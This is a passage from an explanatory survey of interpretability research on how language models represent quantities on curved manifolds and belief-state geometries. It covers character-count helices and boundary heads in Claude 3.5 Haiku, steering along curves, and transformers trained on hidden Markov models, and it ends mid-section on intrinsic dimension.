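Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, then calculated the directions in which these averages vary most, called principal components. Six components were needed to capture 95% of the variance, whereas one would be enough if the averages lay on a straight line. In the first three components, the averages formed a curve that looks like a helix.

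The same representation also appears as a family of ten features in a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as about 35–55 characters for one and about 45–65 for the next, and the ranges widen as the count increases. Two features are usually active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

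*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to represent a curve. It can use a small group of features whose combinations cover the whole space around the curve, or it can assign each feature a section of the curve. The character count features each represent a section. Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve similarly, so the sections don't seem to be specific to one dictionary.

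The curve is a simpler description than the features, but Gurnee and colleagues found the features first. Their early attempts to understand line breaking with only probes and patching made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Fitting a curve also requires knowing which quantity to sort the vectors by, which is easy for a character count but much harder for most of what a model represents.

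### Why the curve ripples

Storing 150 counts along a single direction has serious drawbacks. To keep neighbouring counts clearly apart, the model would need very long vectors for high counts, and normalization would remove most of the benefit. The model could instead give each count its own dimension, which would keep them all apart but use 150 dimensions for one quantity. The vector for a slightly wrong count would also be no closer to the correct vector than the vector for any other wrong count.

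A curve that bends repeatedly through a few dimensions is a compromise that gives neighbouring counts similar vectors and distant counts different ones, and lets all the vectors have about the same length. Gurnee and colleagues showed how such a shape can arise by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled loop.

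Ripples have a side effect called ringing. As two counts move apart, the similarity between their vectors drops below zero, then rises again at a greater distance. Ringing is a form of the interference that superposition causes. It appeared in the model's average vectors, probes and features.

Models may also lack the space to represent larger counts distinctly. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied counting errors in two models with roughly 30 billion parameters. The average vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts. A linear probe could still recover the count when the models answered incorrectly, so the models had the information but failed to use it.

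### Rotating one curve onto another

The model represents the line width on a similar curve at line break tokens. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads detect the margin, using a query computed from the current character count and a key computed from the width at an earlier line break. Their QK circuits rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The heads therefore attend to the line break when the current line is a set number of characters short of the limit.

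A single circle can show the principle. If each character takes up 2.4 degrees, 150 characters make a full turn. A count of 35 is then at 84 degrees, and a line width of 40 is at 96 degrees. If the head rotates every count by 12 degrees, or five characters, the count of 35 lands exactly on the width of 40, and their match, the cosine of the angle between them, is 1. A count of 20 lands at 60 degrees, 36 degrees from the width, and still has a match of 0.81.

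The head's match therefore peaks in the right place, but the peak is far too broad. A second circle makes it sharper. In the last column of the table, the count also turns by 12 degrees per character on this second circle, and the head rotates that circle by 60 degrees. The match in that column is the average over the two circles.

| Count (line width 40) | Characters left | Match with one circle | Match with two circles |
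|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The 0.65 in the last row is an example of ringing. Softmax reduces its effect. If the head's scores are ten times the match, a match of 0.65 gets about a thirtieth of the attention weight that a match of 1 gets.

With either version, the head gives the same result for no characters left as for ten. Adding a second head that doesn't rotate the count can distinguish these cases, since with two circles its match is 1 at a count of 40 and 0.21 at a count of 30. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use this solution. Its boundary heads usually come in sets of about three with different offsets. In one layer, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters left and again between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20,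 and the third's between 5 and 15. The first head's output alone doesn't distinguish 5 characters left from 17, but the sum of all three outputs distinguishes every value in the range.

This method would not work if the model stored the character count and line width along straight lines. The attention score would then contain their product, which keeps growing as the count rises and has no peak near the margin.

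It also requires a curve along which a single fixed linear map can move every count by the same number of characters, since a head can apply only one map. Most curves with many bends have no such map, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, but a combination of circles does, because the head can rotate each circle by its own angle. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to such a combination. Circles capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most possible.

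Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the rotation by plotting the two curves and the angles between them after the head has transformed them. An argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) applies to these plots. If you triple the first coordinate of every query in a head and divide the first coordinate of every key by three, the model computes the same function, but the angles can change. For a query of $(1,1)$ and a key of $(1,0)$, the dot product stays at 1 while the cosine of the angle rises from 0.71 to 0.95. The angle therefore can't be a property of the function the model computes. Rotary position encoding restricts such changes but doesn't rule them out. The stronger evidence for boundary heads is therefore their attention weights, which peak at different distances from the margin.

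### Deciding whether the next word fits

Later layers combine the number of characters left on the line with the length of the expected next word. At about 90% of the model's depth, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each value of each quantity, up to 15 characters. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curved only moderately.

This arrangement makes the decision simple. If the characters left are on one axis and the word length is on another, the aluminum prompt is at $(8, 10)$, and a case with 14 characters left and a four-letter word is at $(14, 4)$. Subtracting the word length from the characters left gives −2 for the aluminum prompt, so the word doesn't fit, and 10 for the other case, so it does. If both quantities increased along the same axis, both cases would be at 18 and no later layer could separate them.

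A flat boundary based on the averages separated real line breaks from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, which means it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one position of each kind, 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the researchers used the actual next word, which the model doesn't always predict.

This part of the explanation is less complete than the account of the boundary heads. It doesn't cover words made of several tokens, or cases with several plausible next words of different lengths. In principle, the model could move probability to the line break from every word that is too long to fit, but it doesn't seem to. At the end of a line, its predictions differed considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

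### Building the count from several heads

Computing the character count takes several heads. Five heads in the model's first layer produce an estimate with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise the $R^2$ to 0.97.

Each of the first-layer heads makes a rough estimate of the characters in the line so far from the number of tokens since the last line break. It attends to the line break for the first $s$ tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to $r$ recent tokens. Since a token has about four characters on average, the head's output corresponds to about $4s$ characters while it attends to the line break and about $4(s+r)$ afterward. With $s=4$ and $r=8$, these are 16 and 48. The OV circuit then adjusts the estimate up if the tokens it reads are longer than average and down if they are shorter.

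These heads switch at different points in the line, so their sum traces a curve. Suppose one head writes along the first axis while the count rises from 0 to 20, and another writes along the second axis from 20 to 40. Their sum moves from $(0,0)$ to $(20,0)$ and then turns towards $(20,20)$, although each head's contribution is a straight line. Heads in the second layer read this first estimate and the token lengths, and produce a more sharply curved and more accurate version.

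### Interventions and "visual illusions"

Gurnee and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the model relies on the six-dimensional subspace. Removing the subspace in one early layer caused a large increase in loss only when the next token was a line break. They also changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average vector for the original count and adding the average for another:

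$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_{c}$$

They did this in three neighbouring layers for the last two tokens, keeping the two tokens' counts six characters apart. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same two interventions worked on a two-dimensional subspace that represents the number of characters left in the line.

These results show that the model uses the subspaces for line breaking, but they would look the same if the 150 averages were arranged differently within the six dimensions. The evidence that the shape matters comes from the weights and behaviour of the boundary heads.

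Gurnee and colleagues also used their knowledge of individual heads to predict a mistake. Some counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the marker "@@", after which the count should start again. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

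They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, originally 0.79. The few that disrupted it severely were mostly connected with code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads generally disrupted it more. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. Gurnee and colleagues compare these errors to visual illusions, in which a misleading cue changes how long a line looks.

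### Open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated part of the study on open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, trained linear probes on every layer and calculated the principal components in the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
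| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Most of these models also had an ordered curve, and sparse autoencoders for three of them contained features that peaked at particular counts. But they differed clearly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best layer was never among the first two, the probes were less accurate, and three components were usually enough, compared with six for Haiku.

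Size alone doesn't explain which models can do the task. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky think training data matters more, especially how much formatted text it contains.

Their evidence is weaker than the original study's in two ways. They didn't intervene on any model, so they can't say whether the models use these curves. They also used only one line width, 150 characters, so the count and the number of characters left always add up to 150, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The original study used a range of widths, which made it possible to distinguish the two.

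*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tests whether the result extends to other ordered quantities. The tests cover bracket nesting depth, indentation, positions in a table and the size of numbers in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B.

- For bracket depth and table columns, all three models had clean one-dimensional structures. The first component held more than 90% of the variance, so these structures were nearly straight. Even a half circle has only 84% in its first component.
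- Table rows and indentation mostly took two to four dimensions, and attention heads built these representations from information at several positions. In Qwen3-4B, however, indentation became one-dimensional in the middle layers.
- The sizes of numbers were spread over four or five dimensions without a clean curve, although linear probes could read them well.

Heads in Qwen3-4B rotated these representations 4 to 10 times as strongly as heads in the Gemma models. But Bassi and Tomar could look for families of features only in the Gemma models, because no sparse autoencoders were available for Qwen3-4B. Their two main findings therefore come from different models. The bracket probe was also unreliable. It was 99% accurate on its training data but only 53–57% accurate on new examples.

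### Straight directions or curved sets

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features are directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle on which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows for features that aren't directions.

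The survey proposes that every such claim specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the data. Changing the definition of a feature can reverse the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. Researchers should also say whether they mean that a linear probe can read the feature or that the model uses it in this form.

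Line breaking shows why this last distinction matters. A linear probe can read the character count very well, but the boundary heads depend on a rotation that isn't possible along a single direction. Yao and colleagues go further and treat the hypothesis as several different claims. Evidence for a direction that a probe reads isn't automatically evidence for a direction that researchers add to change a model's behaviour, even though both are lists of numbers.

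The two views are more compatible than the dispute suggests. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a stream vector as a sum of points, each on the curve or surface for one quantity. Under this description, features can still share the space through superposition, and layers can still read them with linear maps. The shape of a curve determines what a linear map can extract from it. If the character counts lie on a straight line, the map can only scale and shift the count, but if they lie on a circle, it can produce a signal that peaks at a count of 35 and falls off on both sides.

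Modell found such a curve for release years in Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books. Linear readouts from the curve roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and adding vectors that followed the curve changed the years the model gave.

A model may also have a curve and not use it. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct two two-digit numbers and asked for the larger one. The vectors for the numbers lay on a curve, but the model compared them using straight directions:

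1. At the first number, the layer 13 vector contains its size along one direction.
2. A single head in layer 14 copies this information to the position of the second number, where it arrives in a new direction, nearly perpendicular to the one for the second number's size.
3. In the plane of these two directions, a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.
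4. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and six in layer 15 combine the results into one direction that shows which position holds the larger number.

Swapping vectors between prompts supports the last step. When Hindupur and colleagues transferred activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 to one with 3 and 10, the model output 3. The transfer carried the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60 itself. The experiments show that these directions are enough to change the answer, but the model may have other ways to find it.

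The difference from line breaking probably depends on where the comparison happens. Boundary heads compare two quantities inside an attention score, which is a product, so they need curves to produce a peak. Qwen adds two straight representations in the residual stream, and its MLP neurons make the comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku's final decision also uses two nearly perpendicular quantities, so the same model may need curves for one step and little more than straight lines for another.

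In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a vector is straight in this sense. If a feature is a direction, making it stronger moves the vector further along that direction. But if the vector lies on a circle centred on the origin, a small movement along the circle is at right angles to the vector. So they estimated the directions in which a vector can move locally, called its tangent space, and split the vector into a part inside that space and a part perpendicular to it.

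The split worked almost perfectly in a small network trained to do two tasks at once. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the network's ability to reconstruct a list of features but reduced its accuracy at addition on a circle of 53 numbers to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part had the opposite effect.

Mackey and colleagues then applied a lens, which translates middle-layer vectors into vocabulary tokens, to both parts in three language models. Most of the readable content was in the tangent part. Arithmetic was an exception in two models. In OLMo-2 7B, the perpendicular part gave better results than the whole vector, and in Llama-3.2 3B, removing either part made the results worse. Overall, the results suggest that straight directions carry most information about words and concepts. However, the method may underestimate the role of curves, because the lens is a linear map and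 detects only content that corresponds to tokens.

### Steering along a curve

If a model represents a quantity along a curve, steering the model by adding a vector may put it in states that never occur naturally. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the vector is only 22% as far from the centre as the vector for an actual day, so it only weakly indicates any particular day.

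In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the alternative in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged the layer 28 vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's vector with each of 50 points in turn, either along this curve or along a straight line between two answers.

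Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. The table shows how much the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention. Lower values are more natural.

| Task | Straight path | Path along the curve |
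|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for internal vectors that would produce it, without requiring these vectors to follow the curve. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than a straight line was. For days of the week, the $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was much looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

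This is good evidence that the curve matters for controlling a model's output. It is weaker evidence of how the model calculates the answer, because most of the calculation may be over by layer 28 of a 32-layer model.

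## Belief-state geometry in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Researchers discovered the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying the model. For small transformers trained on artificial sequences, they can instead calculate from the training data what shape the residual stream should contain, then check whether it is there. The predicted shape is sometimes a fractal, which is unlikely to appear by accident.

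### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a set of states. At each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. To predict well, the observer has to keep a probability for each state and update these probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

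Suppose there are two states and two tokens. State 1 emits "A" with probability 0.8 and "B" with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. After each token, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees "A" updates it in two steps:

1. Multiply each probability by the chance that its state emits "A", which gives (0.4, 0.1), and divide by the total. The belief is now (0.8, 0.2).
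2. Allow for a possible move. The probability of being in state 1 becomes $0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.1 = 0.74$, so the new belief is (0.74, 0.26).

A single formula covers both steps. If $\eta$ is the belief, and $T^{(x)}$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of emitting token $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$, then

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

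where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total.

A belief over two states is a point on a line segment, and a belief over three is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The general term for these shapes is "simplex".

### Why beliefs can form a fractal

Each token has its own update rule, which maps the simplex into itself. Every belief the observer can reach comes from applying one of these rules to an earlier belief. The set of reachable beliefs is therefore made up of distorted copies of itself, one for each token, and each copy contains further copies.

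The two-state example shows this if we lower the chance of staying in the same state from 0.9 to 0.7. After several tokens, the probability of state 1 is between 0.57 and 0.65 if the latest token was "A", and between 0.35 and 0.43 if it was "B", with a gap between the two ranges. The upper range has its own gap, because the probability is at least 0.64 if the token before was also "A" and at most 0.60 if it was "B". Each earlier token divides the ranges again. With the original 0.9, the ranges for "A" and "B" overlap and the gaps disappear.

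### Finding the fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer develops this geometry when it learns only to predict the next token. The main process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits a token, which matches its state 85% of the time. The reachable beliefs form a fractal in the triangle.

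Shai et al. (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its 64-dimensional residual stream for every possible input. They calculated the correct belief for each input and used linear regression to predict it from the residual stream vector. The predicted points reproduced the fractal formed by the correct beliefs, including much of its fine structure.

A regression with 64 input variables can fit many things, so they ran several controls. Earlier in training, the fractal was blurred or missing, and the error fell as training continued. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, it still worked on the other 80%. When they assigned the same set of beliefs to the wrong inputs, the regression mapped every vector to the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from unrelated data.

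### Beliefs that predict the same next token

In Mess3, different beliefs always imply different probabilities for the next token. A model that represented only those probabilities would therefore also show the fractal.

In other processes, different beliefs about the hidden state can give the same next-token prediction. One example from Shai and colleagues repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Before seeing any tokens, an observer who doesn't know where the cycle begins should expect 0 and 1 equally. After "01", the next token is the random bit, so the prediction is again 50–50, but the observer now knows that the token after the random bit will be 0.

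To test whether a transformer's representations reflect belief states or only next-token predictions, Shai and colleagues trained one on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

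However, this geometry didn't appear in any single layer. It appeared only when the regression was fit to the vectors from all layers joined end to end, which also gave the regression many more inputs. The researchers argue that a layer can drop distinctions that no longer matter for the next token, so the last layer needn't contain the full belief. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require a linear representation.

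A mixture of two Mess3 processes with different parameters gives a cleaner result. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a transformer on sequences that each came entirely from one process or the other, so an observer has to infer both which process is running and which state it is in. Beliefs over the six states vary in five dimensions, but next-token probabilities vary in only two because there are three tokens. A regression on the residual stream after the third of four layers recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of about 0.985. The baseline from an untrained network was about 0.45, presumably because even random layers preserve some information about recent tokens.

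The five-dimensional shape also changes predictably within a sequence, because the belief about each process's states is scaled by the probability that the process is running. As evidence for one process builds up, the other's part of the representation shrinks towards zero.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before it. An attention layer can't calculate beliefs this way because it processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a layer could do instead and compared the result with one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

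A head adds up one contribution from each earlier token. The contribution can depend on the token and its distance, but not easily on combinations of tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore proposed that each token contributes the change in belief that it would justify if it were the only token the observer had seen. If $\pi$ is the belief before any evidence, $b(z_j)$ is the belief after seeing only the token at position $j$, and $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states, the result at position $i$ is

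$$r_i = \pi + \sum_{j\le i}\left(b(z_j)\,T^{\,i-j} - \pi\right)$$

The power of $T$ accounts for the moves that may have happened since position $j$.

In the two-state example with a 0.9 chance of staying in the same state, one "A" raises the probability of state 1 by 0.24, and this effect is multiplied by 0.8 at each later step. The table compares the exact belief with the sum.

| Tokens so far | Exact probability of state 1 | Sum of separate contributions |
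|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| B, A | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| A, A | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| A, A, A | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The sum is close to the correct value when the evidence is mixed, but it overcounts repeated evidence and can exceed 1. In these transformers, the MLP layer then corrects it.

The formula also predicts what the head should look like:

1. In Mess3, let $x$ be the chance of moving to each of the other two states. Any change in belief then shrinks by the factor $1-3x$ at every step.
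2. Each term in the formula must match a head's contribution from one position, which is an attention weight multiplied by the output of the OV circuit.
3. The attention to a given token should therefore fall by the factor $1-3x$ with each further position, whatever the tokens are.
4. The OV circuit's output for each token should point in the direction in which that token alone would move the belief. For Mess3, these directions point to the corners of a triangle.

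With $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, so a token three positions back should get about 0.30 times as much attention as the previous token. The trained head matched this closely, and its OV outputs formed three clusters in the predicted directions. The first position received more attention than predicted, but its OV output was correspondingly shorter. After attention, the residual stream contained the fractal given by the formula. The fractal of exact beliefs, which looks clearly different, appeared after the MLP.

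If $x$ is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative. At $x = 0.5$ the process always leaves its current state, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce the alternating signs. As predicted, models with a single head did worse on such data. In models with two heads, the heads' OV outputs pointed in opposite directions and together reproduced the alternating pattern.

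The theory is most accurate when each state emits its own token between 20% and 60% of the time, and becomes gradually less accurate outside this range. The embeddings at the first two positions lie along the predicted line but point the opposite way, and the researchers don't know why. They also have no equation for the MLP's correction. In models with more layers, the later layers refine the first layer's estimate, according to the published version by Piotrowski and colleagues.

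The formula, which adds up what each token would imply by itself, can't be a general account of how transformers track beliefs. It fails for the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them, because only combinations of tokens help to predict another token there.

Simple cases may also be describable without belief states. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a three-state process, and the model behaved almost exactly like the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues' sum is also a linear function of recent tokens, so the two accounts of the attention layer are largely compatible. They differ more on the MLP, which a purely linear predictor doesn't need.

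### Several hidden processes at once

Representing a belief takes many more dimensions when several things are uncertain. Five independent processes with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ combinations of states, and a belief over all the combinations varies in 242 dimensions. But if the beliefs about the processes are independent, a model can track each process in two dimensions, for a total of ten.

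*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which option transformers use. It combined three Mess3 processes with two processes of another type that also have three-dimensional hidden states. Each of the 432 possible combinations of outputs became one token, so nothing in the data showed that the tokens had parts.

The model nevertheless kept separate beliefs about the five processes. Capturing 95% of the variance would take 135 dimensions for the full belief and 10 for separate beliefs. The trained model used 11. It represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and this separation was already present in the embeddings. The main models' residual streams had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full belief, but models with 480 also kept the processes separate.

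Tracking a separate belief for each process loses information if the processes are correlated. Suppose two processes are either both in state 1 or both in state 2, with equal probability. The belief for each process is (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't show that the states always match. The researchers created milder correlations by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five processes.

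At every noise level tested, the model first compressed its activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens, the number of dimensions stayed close to ten, and with more noise it slowly grew. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for separate representations. But if tracking each process separately gives most of the improvement in prediction, training would reach that solution first even without such a preference.

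### What a linear fit proves

The 2024 experiments showed that a regression can recover belief states from the residual stream, but they didn't test whether the model uses those states or has a mechanism for updating them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) argues that claims about a model's internal states should pass further tests, such as whether the proposed states follow the right transitions on new data and whether changing them has the expected effect.

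Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened this way on the original Mess3 network. They moved the stream vector within the plane the regression had found, so that it represented a different belief, and checked whether the output changed to the prediction for that belief. They compared three ways of finding the plane: ordinary regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights), and distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace where swapping values between inputs has the intended effect.

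| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after intervention | Angle to the plane from distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | – |

The plane that was best for reading the belief was almost useless for changing it. The reason is in how regression assigns weights. Along each of the main directions in which the stream vectors vary, the weight is

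$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Take a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the direction in which the vectors hardly vary dominates. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become 0.495 and 0.099.

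Testing the regression on new data wouldn't have revealed the problem. The Mess3 data contained every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so the faint signal in the low-variance directions was real, but the model's output barely depended on it. Ordinary regression had the same problem with people's years of birth in Llama-2-7B. Swapping values along the direction it found had no more effect than doing nothing, while swapping them along the direction from ridge regression roughly halved the error.

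The ridge result partly supports the original claim, since it shows that the network contains a plane that controls its output as the theory predicts. However, the researchers chose the ridge penalty that gave the best intervention results, so the result doesn't show that any penalty would work. More fundamentally, the experiment can't show that the network uses information about the more distant future, because the researchers intervened at the final normalization, where almost nothing but the unembedding follows, and because in Mess3 the belief and the next-token prediction determine each other. Intervening in an earlier layer of the model trained on two Mess3 processes would test this better.

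### Pretrained models and ordinary text

The processes in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A hidden Markov model with unlimited states can in principle generate any text, but nobody can write down such a model for English, so researchers can't use the theory to predict which shape to look for. A full belief about everything uncertain in a text would also have far more dimensions than the residual stream. Separate representations would need far fewer dimensions, which is one reason to expect them in large models, but the five-process experiment doesn't show that large models have them.

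Given a sequence in the prompt, pretrained language models can predict the output of a hidden Markov model they weren't trained on. Dai and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on sequences from 75 such processes. In most cases, predictions approached the optimum as the sequence got longer. No single known algorithm matched the models' behaviour on all the processes. Interventions showed that a few dimensions of the residual stream affected the predictions, while some earlier layers contained relevant information that later layers didn't use.

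In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied the shape of such representations in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers it had learned to predict the distribution. The model's estimates of the mean lay on a curve in the residual stream. As with the days of the week, steering along the curve worked better than steering along a straight line. Halfway along the straight line from a mean of 300 to 700, the predicted numbers became too spread out. When the mean in the prompt suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on the new value but remained too spread out for about 300 tokens.

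Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language and added a known hidden variable. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the program switched to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. The program had access to the switching rule and Gemma's token probabilities, so it could calculate the correct belief about which direction was active at every token.

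A new model with 110 million parameters was then trained on this text. A ridge regression recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. But a control model, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore reflects recognising the eight styles of text, and only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the model learned how they follow one another.

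The arrangement of the eight states gives stronger evidence for this. Jerpelea averaged the stream vectors for each state, using only text from before the first change, and looked for a plane in which the averages formed a ring. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders, while in the control models its fit was unremarkable. The ring accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages, and Jerpelea didn't test whether the model uses it.

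Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief-like shapes that no one had deliberately planted there. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions and kept 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. If such a shape represents a belief, a position inside it should predict the next token better than the strongest single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, compared with none of three random groups.

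The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because all three random groups would fail 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the real ones. The random groups were mostly larger, too, with 17 to 51 features compared with 4 to 26, which gives a single feature more chances to win. Steering the model also had some effect in one real group, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person. That group scored 0.419, but a random group reached 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, mainly because no texts have reliable labels for the hidden variables.

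Goodfire's *Stories in space* follows a model's activations through a curved space of emotions as the model reads short stories. The stories are natural text, but again there is no known process from which to predict the shape. To get such a prediction, Jerpelea proposes choosing a variable such as syntax, estimating from the training text how it changes from token to token, deriving the expected geometry, and looking for it in a model with public training data, such as OLMo.

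## How the dimension of representations changes from layer to layer

Researchers can also measure the shape of a model's vectors without predicting it first. They run the model on thousands of passages of ordinary text, take one vector per passage at each layer, and treat each layer's vectors as a cloud of points. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the cloud could vary in up to 4,096 independent ways. The number of independent ways it actually varies is called its intrinsic dimension. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension are usually in the tens, and they tend to rise in the early layers and fall in later ones.

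Some researchers interpret the rise in dimension as the stage where a model works out the meaning of a text. There is some evidence for this, but the dimension estimates also depend on how the vectors spread out as they grow longer and on which words the passages end with.

### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced a method that needs only two distances for each point: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second-nearest. It works as follows:

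1. Draw a ball around a point that just reaches the second-nearest neighbour. Only one other point, the nearest neighbour, lies inside it.
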